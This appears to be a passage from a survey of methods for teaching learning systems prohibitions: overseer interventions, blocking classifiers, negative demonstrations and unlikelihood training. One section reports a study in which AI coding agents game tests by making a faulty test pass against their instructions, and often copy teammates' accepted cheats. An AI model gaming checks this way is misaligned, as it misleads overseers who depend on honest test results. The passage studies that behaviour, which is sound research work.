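A learner can sometimes work out these earlier causes by itself. Luo and colleagues describe a safety driver who brakes hard just before a collision. Copying the driver would teach the car to brake hard, but reinforcement learning spreads the penalty back to the choices that led there, so the car can learn to avoid that position. This depends on the driver being able to stop the car in time. Otherwise, the learner discovers the causes of the harm only by having accidents.

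Another option is to forbid something that happens earlier and is easier to see. A passenger who cannot judge braking distances can still read a speedometer and object when the car exceeds a limit. But someone who understands braking has to set that limit, so this approach still requires skill from the person who writes the rule, though not from the overseer.

### The cost of blocking too much

The classifier scores each action between 0 and 1, and the system blocks any action that scores above a threshold. A low threshold lets few violations through but also stops many harmless actions. Saunders and colleagues recommend starting with a very low threshold and raising it until the learner can master the task.

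Because violations are rare, even a low rate of false alarms can mean that most blocked actions are harmless. Suppose a threshold low enough to catch every violation in Pong also stops 5% of harmless actions. Early in training, with one violation in 166 observations, the classifier would block about eight harmless actions for each forbidden one. Once the learner has improved and attempts a violation only once in 100,000 observations, the classifier would block about 5,000 harmless actions for each forbidden one. If each block also brings a penalty, almost all the penalties would then be for harmless actions. Some of those actions will be good ones, such as a low return in Pong that comes near the forbidden strip without entering it.

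In simulations by Pronovost and colleagues, false alarms harmed learning more than missed alarms did. The learner had to land a spacecraft, and each intervention was an emergency stop that ended the attempt. When 90% of full-length attempts drew a false alarm, the trained learner still landed successfully 91% of the time, but at 99% its success rate dropped to 61%. When the overseer instead missed 99% of the moments that called for a stop, the success rate was 95%. A false alarm prevents the learner from seeing the rest of the attempt, whereas a missed one only weakens the signal. These success rates count only landings after training, and with a real spacecraft any missed alarm could have meant a crash.

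A classifier that enforces a rule perfectly can also block good play, if the rule forbids it. In Space Invaders, a player can shoot a slit through one of its own barriers and attack from behind it. The rule against shooting the barriers excludes this tactic. In the experiment, the learner did not seem to use the tactic anyway, and the blocking did not lower its scores, but a stronger learner might have lost points. An overseer who does not play the game would probably not know that the tactic exists, so she could enforce the rule perfectly without realizing that it can lower scores.

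### What people mean when they step in

In the Atari experiments, the learner received points from the game, so the overseer had to convey only the prohibition. Much of the later work on robots uses interventions to convey more than prohibitions. Luo and colleagues, for example, gave their learner no reward for the task. The last step before each intervention scored −1 and every other step scored 0, so the learner tried to avoid being interrupted.

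In one simulation, an overseer who scored about 20 at making a two-legged figure walk, on a scale where 100 is expert level, trained a learner that scored 103. A learner that imitated the same overseer's corrections scored only 12. But the simulated overseer decided when to step in by using an expert's estimates of how well things were going. With estimates derived from a performer at the 10% level instead, the first learner's score fell to 34. The overseer therefore needed to judge walking well, even without being able to control the figure well. Keeping a robot off a lawn requires much less judgment.

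Even accurate objections may not teach the task. Pronovost and colleagues set up a rule that stopped the spacecraft when it descended too fast near the ground. A learner trained only to avoid interventions stayed away from the ground and never landed. Their remedy starts from a policy π₀ that already has some skill, and maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\big(-\phi(s_t,a_t)-\omega\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}[\pi(s_t)\,\|\,\pi_0(s_t)]\big)\Big]$$

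Here φ is the probability of an intervention, γ makes later steps count for less, and D_KL measures how far the new policy departs from the old one. When the weight ω is small, the learner keeps its existing behavior except where that behavior leads to interventions. The learner learned to land when trained this way. These tests used only simulated overseers, which behave differently from real ones.

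Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, recorded eight people supervising simulated robot arms on three tasks, in 24 training runs. The supervisors could take over the controls, as is now common in robotics. The researchers used a well-trained policy to estimate the value of each state and action. Just before a takeover, the robot's actions were about as good as at other times, but the robot had stopped making progress or begun to lose it. The supervisors' corrections were often poor, worse than both human demonstrations and the choices of the same kind of policy.

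So people often take over because the agent is making no progress, rather than because it is about to do something forbidden. A classifier trained on such takeovers by Saunders and colleagues' method could treat ordinary actions as forbidden because they followed a period of slow progress. Some training schemes already fail to distinguish the two cases. *GAINS* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives a simulated robot the same penalty of −1 for breaking a safety rule as for the step before a person intervenes.

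Their study also shows how much the timing of interventions varies. Two operators watched 100 videos of robots failing at tasks, viewing each video five times, and marked when they would step in. More than half of the interventions differed in timing by over a third of a second. For one operator, 13% differed by over 3.3 seconds. A parcel robot moving at walking pace, about 1.4 metres per second, covers more than four metres in that time, so an overseer this inconsistent would often be too late to keep it off the grass. People might be more consistent about a visible boundary than about a task that is gradually going wrong, but the study did not test this. Slowing everything down, as Saunders and colleagues did, gives the overseer more time, but it is much easier in a video game than in traffic.

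Machines can do some of the prompting when a robot gets stuck. In *UniIntervene*, Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026) argue that most of the human effort in this kind of training goes into attempts that are safe but stuck. Their system detects when progress has stalled and uses a memory of earlier interventions to steer the robot back towards a promising state. Across five tasks on a real robot arm, people controlled 14.6% of the training steps, compared with 34.3% under a leading earlier method, and the average success rate rose from 81% to 88%. A follow-up, *UniIntervene++* (2026), keeps human takeover as a safety backstop. Leaving stalls to the machine and safety to people suits unskilled overseers, who can stop a robot at a clear boundary without the task skill needed to get a stuck one moving again.

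When people still intervene for several reasons, the learner needs to know which one applied. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) recommends recording who acted at each step and why control changed hands. It also warns against crediting the robot's earlier actions with a success that came only after a person took over. *Harnessing human expertise for high-precision robotic assembly in industrialized construction* (2026) applies part of this with building installers, who take over to stop dangerous situations, such as a part wedging deeply, or to give the robot practice at recovering from rare situations, but not to correct slightly inefficient work. If the record distinguishes these two kinds of takeover, or if people can flag unacceptable actions separately, a classifier can learn what the installers forbid without also learning how they prefer to do the job.

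## Failed attempts, deliberate violations and other negative examples

An intervention requires someone to watch the learner while it practises. Recordings of people doing a task badly are easier to collect, because people produce them whenever they try something difficult. Grollman and Billard (2012), in *Robot Learning from Failed Demonstrations*, point out that researchers often have to master a task before they can demonstrate it, and then discard their failed attempts. Those attempts could serve as *negative examples*, behaviour that the learner should avoid. How much a learner can learn from a negative example depends on what was wrong with the behaviour.

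### Four kinds of poor demonstration

| Kind | On the campus | What the learner may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt that fails | A visitor looks for the library, gives up and goes home | This route does not reach the library, but a similar one might |
| Clumsy success | The newcomer arrives after 20 minutes | This route works and apparently breaks no rule, but a better one may exist |
| Deliberate display of what not to do | A gardener steps onto the lawn in front of the camera and shakes her head | Something in the recording breaks a rule |
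| Unnoticed violation | A student cuts across a corner of the lawn and arrives after 11 minutes | Nothing reliable, because the recording looks like a good demonstration |

The visitor's failure is not evidence of a prohibition. He may have walked only where everyone is allowed to walk, and a robot that treated his whole route as forbidden would refuse to use the main gate. The gardener's display doesn't show how skilled she is, since she could easily have crossed the lawn. The student's recording is the most dangerous of the four because a learner that trusts it will conclude that grass is allowed, and only other evidence can correct the mistake.

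Research on negative examples often groups failed attempts with deliberate violations. *Ergodic imitation* (Kalinowska, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2021) defines negative demonstrations to include both unsuccessful attempts and explicit displays of what not to do. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Leveraged Gaussian Processes* (Lee, Choi and Oh) uses a single parameter, called proficiency, to generate both good and bad demonstrations. A skilled person who breaks the rules has no obvious place on that scale.

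### Searching near a failure

In *Imitation and Reinforcement Learning from Failed Demonstrations* (2011), Grollman and Billard assume that the person is trying to do the task and tries to correct each failure on the next attempt. If so, a failed attempt shows roughly what success would look like. The person is probably already doing the parts that stay the same across attempts correctly, and is probably still working out how to do the parts that vary.

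Their robot copies the parts that agree and experiments with the parts that vary. At each moment it chooses a speed x from what they call a Donut distribution. In its simplest form, this is a wide bell curve, counted twice, minus a narrow one:

$$D(x)=2\,\mathcal{N}(x;\mu,\sigma_{\text{wide}}^2)-\mathcal{N}(x;\mu,\sigma_{\text{narrow}}^2)$$

Both curves are centred on μ, the average speed in the failed attempts. Suppose people trying to launch a ball move the robot's arm at an average of 50 centimetres per second, with a standard deviation of 5. Ordinary imitation would use 50. At maximum exploration, the Donut curve drops to zero at 50 and, in one of Grollman and Billard's illustrations, peaks three standard deviations away on either side, so the robot would try about 35 or 65. When the attempts agree closely, the curve is almost an ordinary bell curve, and the robot does what the people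 did.

The researchers tested the method on two tasks that used a single joint of a robot arm, with two failed attempts by a person as the only starting data. Without a score for how close each try came, the robot needed 4.2 tries on average to flip a foam block onto its end and 6.7 to launch a ball into a basket. When the researchers added a score, the method needed about as many tries as a leading reinforcement learning algorithm on the block (4.3 compared with 4.6) and fewer on the basket (7.7 compared with 11), with much less variation. People needed 5.2 tries on the block and 3.5 on the basket. The demonstrators were members of the researchers' own laboratory, and the basket task had only three sets of starting data.

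The method did not scale well. In simulated mini-golf and a more abstract search task, the robot had to find up to four numbers at once, using six people's failed attempts. The best strategy overall was to search near the person's last attempt and ignore the others. On one of the harder versions, this took 335 tries with one person's data, while a method that also steered away from each known failure took 6,547. With another person's data, the first strategy took 198 tries and the second took 59. The failures therefore seem to have helped mostly because they were close to success, and less because they showed which mistakes to avoid.

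*Learning from Failed Demonstrations in Unreliable Systems*, by Rai, de Chambrier and Billard, reports a similar result from a ping-pong experiment. Thirteen people controlled a robot that launched a ball with one arm and tried to hit it with the other. They hit it on 53 of 266 tries. When the learner had to find only the right timing, starting from five human attempts was no better than starting from five random ones. When it also had to find the launch speed, the human attempts helped. After its first success, the robot hit the ball more consistently than the people did, although the people reached ten successes in roughly half as many tries. Rai and colleagues graded the robot's tries by their distance from earlier human successes, so it did not learn from failure alone.

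All of this depends on the demonstrator trying to succeed. The Donut distribution makes behaviour close to the demonstration more likely, which is the wrong response to a deliberate violation. A robot using it that watched the gardener cross the lawn might try crossing a few metres to the left.

### Matching successes and moving away from failures

Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Failure*, combine both kinds of recording. They note that for some tasks it may be easier to fail on purpose than to succeed. Their method describes each recording by its *features*, numbers such as the minutes taken or the number of lawn crossings. The learner's policy has to match the average features of the successes while moving away from those of the failures. Osa and colleagues give the objective, which in slightly simplified notation is

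$$\max_{\pi,w,z}\ H(\pi)+\sum_{k} w_k z_k-\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_k w_k^2$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\phi_k^{S}]=\tilde{\phi}_k^{S}\quad\text{and}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\phi_k^{F}]-\tilde{\phi}_k^{F}=z_k$$

Here φ̃ is the average of feature k in the recordings, and 𝔼 is its average under the learner's policy. S marks trips that start where the successful recordings start, and F marks those that start where the failed ones do. The entropy H measures how evenly the policy spreads its choices, and including it keeps the policy from favoring some choices more than the recordings require. z is the gap between the policy and the failures on each feature, and w is the feature's weight in the learned reward. The last term keeps the weights small. The algorithm lowers λ step by step, so it fits the successes first and then gives more importance to the failures.

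For a given gap, the best weight is

$$w_k=\frac{z_k}{\lambda}$$

Suppose the successes are the newcomer's walks from the main gate, and the failures are walks by students who crossed the lawn from a side gate in 6 minutes. The paved route from the side gate takes 10 minutes. Early in training, the robot crosses the lawn on half of its trips from the side gate, so it averages 0.5 crossings and 8 minutes. With λ = 1, the weight for crossing is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, which discourages crossing. But the weight for minutes is 8 − 6 = +2, which also rewards the robot for being slow, because the students who broke the rule were fast.

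The successes add to the problem because, if time is one of the features, the robot has to match the newcomer's average of 20 minutes from the main gate. Its designers can prevent both effects by leaving time out of the features and handling speed separately, but this requires them to know in advance which features the prohibition might involve.

Shiarlis and colleagues found that, on simulated and real robot data, their method learned faster and generalised better than the same approach without failures, especially when there were few successes. These results concern task performance, and a learned weight penalises behaviour without prohibiting it.

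### Doing better than the demonstrators

Kalinowska and colleagues used recordings from an earlier study in which 24 people tried to swing up a simulated pole, hinged to a moving cart, and balance it upright. Each person made 90 attempts of 30 seconds. For each person, the researchers took three positive demonstrations from among the best attempts in the final set of 30, and three negative ones from the failures in the first set. Participants were trying to succeed even in the negative demonstrations.

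Their method records how much time a demonstration spends in each state, such as each combination of the pole's angle and speed. It then adds up these distributions:

$$\phi(x)=\sum_j w_j\,d_j(x)$$

Here d_j(x) is the share of time that demonstration j spends in state x. The weight w_j is positive for a good demonstration and negative for a bad one. A controller moves the cart so that the time it spends in each state matches φ as closely as possible. A movement that matches φ perfectly is called "ergodic", which gives the method its name. Because the method ignores the order of events, it does not copy the timing of people's hesitations and corrections.

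With only the positive demonstrations, the controller did about as well as the participants or slightly better. With the three failures added, it kept the pole up significantly longer than the participants did in their best attempts, and longer than the controller trained on positive demonstrations alone. One participant's successful attempts kept the pole up for 5.6 seconds on average. The controller trained on those attempts kept it up for less than 5 seconds, but with the same person's failures added, it performed almost as well as one trained on expert demonstrations.

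Some of the skill came from the controller, which planned ahead using a model of how the cart and pole move. It used the demonstrations mainly to learn where the pole should be, which people can show without being able to keep it there.

Kalinowska and colleagues also trained a controller on three failures and no successes. They started from a distribution that gave every state equal weight and subtracted the failures. The controller got the pole upright after about 20 seconds. This presumably worked because a pole in a failed attempt spends most of its time hanging or swinging low, so subtracting those positions leaves few others. By contrast, subtracting the lost visitor's route from a map of the campus would leave the library, but also the car park and every other building. The researchers consider it impractical to learn most tasks from negative demonstrations alone.

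A hanging pole breaks no rule, and the controller has to move it through low positions to raise it. Their test with a simulated robot arm is closer to learning a prohibition. The arm had to wipe a table without getting too close to an object, and the researchers recorded demonstrations by controlling it from a keyboard. A controller trained on five positive demonstrations sometimes hit the object. One trained on two negative demonstrations rarely did, but it cleaned little of the table. With three positive and two negative demonstrations, the arm had no collisions in ten runs and typically covered the whole table. This is encouraging, but a controller that collided in a quarter of its runs would still have no collisions in about one of every 18 ten-run tests. The method also makes the arm less likely to enter a region but doesn't prevent it from doing so. The researchers note that designers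 can add hard limits, but someone then has to specify them.

### Expert and undesirable recordings together

Trying things out is risky when a violation does real harm. *Offline* imitation avoids this by learning only from stored recordings. Hoang, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning What to Do and What Not To Do*, developed an offline method called ContraDICE that uses a few good recordings, a few bad ones and a large unlabelled collection. Its objective is

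$$\min_{\pi}\ D_{\mathrm{KL}}(d^{\pi}\,\|\,d^{G})-\alpha\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(d^{\pi}\,\|\,d^{B})$$

where d is the share of time spent on each combination of state and action, by the learner's policy (π), in the good data (G) and in the bad data (B). The first term pulls the learner towards the good behaviour and the second pushes it away from the bad. Hoang and colleagues proved that the objective is convex in d^π as long as α is at most 1, so that an algorithm cannot get stuck in a solution that is only locally the best.

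In practice, two classifiers compare the labelled data with a reference pool, which combines the good and unlabelled recordings. For each action in a given state, they estimate that it is g times as common in the good data as in the pool, and b times as common in the bad data. The method then gives the action a score:

$$\text{score}=\log g-\alpha\log b$$

With α = 0.5, an action that is nine times as common in the bad data as in the pool loses about 1.1 points. If it is three times as common in the good data as in the pool, it gains about 1.1 points and ends at zero. The method therefore lets good evidence offset bad, which makes sense for a clumsy movement but could leave a violation unpenalized if good demonstrators often commit it.

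The experiments covered nine simulated tasks, including running on two or four legs, opening a door with a robot hand and working in a kitchen. Each of the 18 data sets had one expert recording, ten bad ones and an unlabelled collection that included 30 more expert recordings. On a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and an expert about 100, ContraDICE averaged 94.1, compared with 78.8 for a version that ignored the bad recordings. On the task of moving an object with the hand, using the bad recordings raised the score from 34.5 to 92.1. The bad recordings did not help every method. SafeDICE, an earlier method designed to avoid undesirable behaviour, averaged 19.5, and a simple adaptation of another method averaged 9.2.

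Hoang and colleagues motivate their work with traffic violations and unsafe medical treatment, but their bad recordings mostly show low skill, such as random movement. Their results show that examples of poor performance can make a learner more skilled, but not whether it would avoid a forbidden action that gets the task done faster. The method also assumes correct labels, so an unnoticed violation among the good recordings would count in favour of the forbidden action.

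### Which step was wrong?

Xie, Li and Zhang note in *Learning Virtual Grasp with Failed Demonstrations via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that earlier methods often ignored or filtered out failed demonstrations because they were hard to use alongside successful ones. One reason for the difficulty is that a label on a whole recording does not show which part was bad.

Suppose a student's trip across campus has five steps, and a warden labels the whole recording "bad". Given that exactly one step is forbidden, the robot first assigns each a 20% probability of being the forbidden one. It then receives two recordings labelled "good". One shows a newcomer who takes steps 1, 2 and 5 but turns the wrong way at the fountain. The other shows a librarian who takes every step except crossing the lawn. The warden never labels an innocent trip "bad" but labels one in ten trips with a violation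 "good".

| Step in the bad trip | After the bad trip | After the newcomer's trip | After the librarian's trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Enter by the main gate | 20% | 4.3% | 0.9% |
| 2. Walk to the fountain | 20% | 4.3% | 0.9% |
| 3. Turn left | 20% | 43.5% | 8.8% |
| 4. Cross the lawn | 20% | 43.5% | 88.5% |
| 5. Climb the library steps | 20% | 4.3% | 0.9% |

Each good trip divides by ten the odds that any step in it is forbidden. The newcomer's trip is therefore evidence that the gate, the fountain and the library steps are allowed, but it doesn't help the robot tell whether the rule is against turning left or crossing the lawn, because she did neither. If the robot had only her trip to learn from, it might avoid the left turn and so rule out the 12-minute path. The prohibition it learned would then be too broad because of her low skill, even though she knows the rule perfectly well. The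 librarian, who knows the way, provides the evidence that the left turn is allowed.

The calculation is easy only because exactly one step is forbidden. If any combination of the five steps could be at fault, there would be 31 possible explanations instead of five. Some rules also depend on a combination, such as a rule against carrying parcels through a room during an exam.

Shortcuts for assigning blame can go badly wrong. A learner that put the most blame on the end of a trip, on the theory that trips go wrong shortly before they end, would here mainly blame the library steps. Grollman and Billard's assumption that people agree on the parts they do correctly also fails, because if three students all cross the lawn at the same point, their agreement makes the crossing look correct.

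Demonstrating a violation deliberately can avoid most of the problem. The gardener can start the recording at the edge of the lawn, so that it contains only the step onto the grass. She needs to know the rule and where the violation begins, but she doesn't need to know the way to the library.

### Does showing a violation teach it?

The gardener's demonstration also shows the robot that the lawn will bear a person's weight and leads towards the library, which a learner looking for a faster route could use. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested something similar in 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents running on six commercial models.

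The agents had to solve programming problems in which one test was faulty, so every correct solution failed it. They were told not to write code tailored to the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass. In some conditions the agents could read a shared record of their teammates' code, labelled to show whether the system had accepted it. Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model.

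Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. Among those who saw a teammate's cheat with the label "accepted", 94% did. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved just one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record (34%) cheated as well. Elsewhere, a line in the record saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the teammate reduced copying only from 96% to 68%. Rejection clearly helped compared with acceptance, but it left cheating far more common than among agents who worked alone. (These figures come from different experiments, so the comparison is rough.)

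Vaid offers two explanations for why agents copied cheats. The first is that agents may treat the label "accepted" as permission, since many cited it in their written reasoning. Even with no cheat to copy, 30 of 68 agents cheated when told that the system accepted code that passed the visible tests, compared with 4 of 68 when not told this. But permission does not explain why agents copied a cheat labelled as rejected. The second explanation is that the cheat showed them a method that worked when every honest solution failed. In one experiment, showing agents a working cheat with no author or label raised the number who cheated from 4 of 60 to 12 of 60.

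The second explanation matters more for teaching prohibitions, because a teacher would not label a violation as acceptable. It suggests that showing a violation is riskiest when the learner does not already know how to break the rule and has no good way to succeed while following it. The parcel robot has a paved path, so its situation is easier than that of Vaid's agents.

Explicit warnings worked better than a rejection label. When the cheat had no label, one chat message that named the faulty test and repeated the rule brought cheating down to 20%. In a separate experiment with one cheater in the record, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. The same kind of message was much less effective once the system had accepted the cheat, and 82% still cheated. A note in the record above an honest agent's code had almost no effect, so placement also mattered.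 For the gardener, this suggests saying "keep off the grass" before or during the display, instead of leaving the robot to find a label on the recording afterwards.

Not every model copied the cheats it saw. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test in all of them. Among the other agents, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had not. The difference was smaller when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, with rates of 39% and 32%.

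Vaid's agents read the violations while they worked, without being retrained on them. When a model only reads a negative example, a label such as "rejected" is just more text for it to interpret. Training on the example can directly lower the probability that the model produces the forbidden output.

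## Unlikelihood training: lowering the probability of forbidden outputs

Suppose a visitor asks the chatbot on the university's website for the quickest way to the library, and it tells him to cut across the lawn. The newcomer could not write better directions, but she can mark this answer as wrong. Unlikelihood training lets the chatbot learn from her mark.

### The loss and its first uses

Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, introduced the method. If the model gives a forbidden token c the probability p_c, the unlikelihood loss is

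$$-\log(1-p_c)$$

The loss is zero when p_c is zero, 0.69 when p_c is 0.5 and 4.6 when p_c is 0.99. Welleck and colleagues added it to the ordinary loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log p(x_t)-\alpha\sum_{c\in C}\log(1-p_c)$$

Here x_t is the token a human writer used at position t, C is the set of tokens forbidden there, and α sets the weight of the penalty. All the probabilities depend on the text so far.

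Welleck and colleagues chose forbidden tokens to reduce repetition, not to enforce rules of conduct. Language models of the time often got stuck repeating themselves. One of them, continuing a sentence about the languages in a song, wrote "Portuguese" dozens of times in a row. The researchers penalised words that had already appeared in the passage, unless the human writer had also repeated them at that point. In a second stage, they let the model write continuations and penalised the tokens in any repeated phrase.

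When the original model always chose its most probable word, 44.2% of the four-word sequences in its continuations were repeats, compared with 0.6% in human text. The first stage reduced the model's rate to 28.3% and the second to 5.8%. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts real text, rose only from 25.6 to 26.7. Crowdworkers found the new model's continuations more natural than the original's in 82% of comparisons.

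A program can find repeated phrases without human help. Contradictions are harder to detect automatically, but most people notice them easily. In *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training* (2019), Li, Roller and colleagues used sentence pairs with labels derived from crowdworkers' annotations. In one pair, a speaker says she does not like running, then says she loves it. The researchers applied the ordinary loss to the consistent pairs and the unlikelihood loss to about 110,000 contradictory ones.

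Unlikelihood training raised the share of test cases in which the model favoured a neutral reply over a contradictory one from 18% to 78%. Li and colleagues suspect that the initial figure was low because contradictions reuse so many words from the sentence they contradict. When the choice was between a contradiction and a reply that followed from the earlier sentence, the model's preference for the latter rose from 72% to 96%. In full conversations, which are closer to real use, its preference for neutral replies rose from 37% to 70%. Its perplexity on ordinary conversation rose slightly, from 11.4 to 11.9.

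### Where the removed probability goes

Probabilities have to add up to one, so when a forbidden token loses probability, other tokens gain it. A language model first computes a score for each token, called a *logit* and written z, and then converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The gradient of the loss in each logit shows which tokens gain. By the chain rule, it is the slope of the loss in p_c multiplied by the slope of p_c in that logit. For the forbidden token and for any other token i, this gives

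$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_c}=\frac{1}{1-p_c}\cdot p_c(1-p_c)=p_c$$

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_i}=\frac{1}{1-p_c}\cdot(-p_c\,p_i)=-\frac{p_c\,p_i}{1-p_c}$$

Training moves each logit in the opposite direction to its gradient, so the forbidden token's logit falls and the other logits rise in proportion to their tokens' current probabilities.

Two chatbots can each give the visitor one of three answers, which we treat as single tokens. Both favour the lawn, but the strong chatbot's second choice is the paved path, while the weak one's is the newcomer's detour by the fountain.

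| Answer | Strong model: probability | Strong model: gradient | Weak model: probability | Weak model: gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross the lawn (forbidden) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Take the paved path (competent) | 0.3 | −0.45 | 0.1 | −0.15 |
| Wander round by the fountain (incompetent) | 0.1 | −0.15 | 0.3 | −0.45 |

The newcomer makes the same rejection in both cases, but the answer that gains the most probability is the competent one in the strong model and the incompetent one in the weak model. Her rejection doesn't indicate which of the permitted answers is better, so the ability to favor the better one must already be in the model.

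Repeated training exaggerates whatever preference the model had. If training follows these gradients in small steps until the lawn falls to 1%, the strong model recommends the paved path about 95% of the time and the fountain 4%. Deleting the lawn and rescaling the other two answers would have given 75% and 25%. In the weak model, the same steps take the fountain to 95%. (In a real network the logits share parameters and do not move independently, so these figures show only the direction of the effect.)

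The strong model's second most likely answer might also be the same violation in different words. If it were "walk over the grass", that answer would gain the most probability until someone rejected it too.

The ordinary half of the loss trains the model to imitate the written answer, whether or not its writer is skilled. Suppose α is 1 and a librarian writes "take the paved path" as the answer to imitate. In the strong model, the combined loss then pushes the path up by 1.15, the fountain up by 0.05, and the lawn down by 1.2. If the newcomer writes her own route instead, the fountain goes up by 1.05 and the path by only 0.15. The prohibition is equally strong in both cases, since the lawn still goes down by 1.2, but the newcomer's answer also teaches the model her detour.

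Unlikelihood training also imposes only a soft constraint, because it makes violations rare without ruling them out. The gradient on the forbidden token equals its probability, so the updates shrink as the token becomes rarer. In the example above, reducing the lawn's probability from 1% to 0.5% takes about as many steps as reducing it from 60% to 1%. To rule out violations, the university would still need a filter that blocks the answer before the visitor sees it.

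### Harmless words and unstable training

Most of the tokens in a bad answer are harmless, but Li and colleagues penalised every token in a contradictory sentence, including words such as "I" and "the".

Suppose the librarian's answer begins "You can take" and the rejected one begins "You can cut". After "You", the ordinary loss raises the probability p of "can" and the unlikelihood loss lowers it. For that word, the combined loss is

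$$-\log p-\alpha\log(1-p)$$

which is smallest when p = 1/(1 + α). With α = 1, training pulls "can" towards 50%, even though both writers used it. With α = 0.1, it settles at 91%, but the penalty on "cut" is then only a tenth as strong.

Tuan and Wang (2024), in *A Gradient Analysis Framework for Rewarding Good and Penalizing Bad Examples*, think unlikelihood training easily breaks a model's language partly because it penalizes words that good and bad answers share. In one experiment, the good and bad examples contained the same reply and differed only slightly in the text before it. Unlikelihood training made the models better at telling good examples from bad ones but worse at predicting the replies in the good examples.

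Tuan and Wang also write that the gradient "explodes" as the probability of the forbidden token, p_c, approaches one. The gradient of the loss with respect to p_c does grow without limit, since its size is 1/(1 − p_c), but the derivative of p_c with respect to the token's logit contains a factor of 1 − p_c, which cancels the denominator. They apply their claim to the logit of the good token, where the penalty's gradient has size p_c p_i/(1 − p_c) and p_i is the good token's probability. Since p_i cannot exceed 1 − p_c, this gradient cannot exceed p_c. Welleck and colleagues had already analyzed the gradients with respect to the logits, which do not explode.

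*Negative Self-Distillation* (Pei, Wei and colleagues, 2026) also warns of exploding gradients, but its appendix derives a logit gradient of at most one. The loss itself has no upper limit, so it can spike alarmingly during training.

Pei and colleagues identify a more serious problem in the same derivation. The unlikelihood gradient is largest for the tokens the model is most certain of, and these are mostly punctuation and grammatical words. Other penalties distribute the pressure differently:

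| Penalty on a token with probability p | Slope in the probability | Gradient in the logit | Gradient at p = 0.01 | Gradient at p = 0.6 | Gradient at p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − p), the unlikelihood loss | 1/(1 − p) | p | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| log p | 1/p | 1 − p | 0.99 | 0.40 | 0.01 |
| p | 1 | p(1 − p) | 0.0099 | 0.24 | 0.0099 |
| 1/(2 − p) | 1/(2 − p)² | p(1 − p)/(2 − p)² | 0.0025 | 0.12 | 0.0097 |

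All four penalties depend only on the probability of the rejected token, so they all divide the probability it loses among the other tokens in the same proportions. Changing the penalty can protect the model's grammar, but the model cannot learn from it that the paved path is better than the fountain.

### Comparing the rejected word with an alternative

Adolphs, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *The Cringe Loss*, compare each rejected token with an alternative that the model itself proposes. CRINGE stands for "ContRastive Iterative Negative GEneration". The method draws the alternative at random from the model's most probable tokens, leaving out the rejected one, and favours the more probable among them. If the rejected token has the logit z⁻ and the alternative z⁺, the loss is

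$$\log\big(1+e^{\,z^{-}-z^{+}}\big)$$

Each step lowers the rejected token's logit and raises the alternative's by the same amount. Once the alternative's logit is much higher, each step barely changes either one.

In the strong chatbot, the method picks the path three times in four and the fountain once in four. Averaged over these draws, the path's logit rises by 0.50 and the fountain's by 0.21. The split is a little more even than with unlikelihood, but the option the model already favoured still gains most. Adolphs and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes a model good enough to suggest reasonable alternatives. The method also applies the loss to every token of a rejected answer, so it still pushes down the probability of harmless words.

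After training, the model writes new answers, a classifier labels them as good or bad, and training starts again with the labeled answers added. The second round can catch violations that the model has only reworded.

The researchers tested whether a chatbot would respond to abusive messages without becoming abusive itself. The original model's replies were safe 59.4% of the time. Unlikelihood training raised this to 86.7%, one round of CRINGE to 94.5% and repeated rounds to 99.9%. In a test of avoiding contradictions, the corresponding figures were 79.3%, 92.3%, 95.3% and 96.5%. In ordinary conversation, the trained models' replies overlapped with human replies at least as much as the original model's did.

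The 99.9% figure probably overstates CRINGE's performance, because the classifier that graded the replies had also labelled the model's answers during training. But CRINGE also scored better on a separate toxicity detector. The replies show that a safe answer needs little skill. The trained model responded to one obscene message with sympathy, followed by "Do you have any pets? I have a cat."

### Sparing the grammar

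Negative Self-Distillation, the method of Pei and colleagues, tries to penalise only the words that make an answer bad. They used it to improve mathematical reasoning, without human raters. The model first solves a problem and then writes an instruction describing a careless student who would get it wrong. A frozen copy of the model reads the solution twice, once with this instruction and once without. For each token in the solution, the method computes a *gate*:

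$$G=\max(0,\ p_{\text{careless}}-p_{\text{ordinary}})$$

If the careless instruction does not make a token more likely, the gate is zero and the token is not penalized. Otherwise, the penalty is G/(2 − p), where p is the token's probability in the model being trained. Another term keeps this model close to the original.

If a careless instruction raises the campus chatbot's probability of "lawn" from 5% to 40%, and that of "the", elsewhere in the answer, from 99.0% to 99.2%, plain unlikelihood would push "the" down about 20 times as hard as "lawn". The gate and the new penalty together would push "lawn" down more than 200 times as hard as "the".

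Across seven mathematics benchmarks, the method raised average scores by 2.3, 7.5 and 6.0 percentage points for models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. When the researchers removed the term that ties the model to its original version, training collapsed after about 120 steps. Even with the gate, stylistic words had 2.6 to 3.5 times the average weight of task-relevant words in a sample of 100 questions, compared with 5.4 times under a leading alternative.

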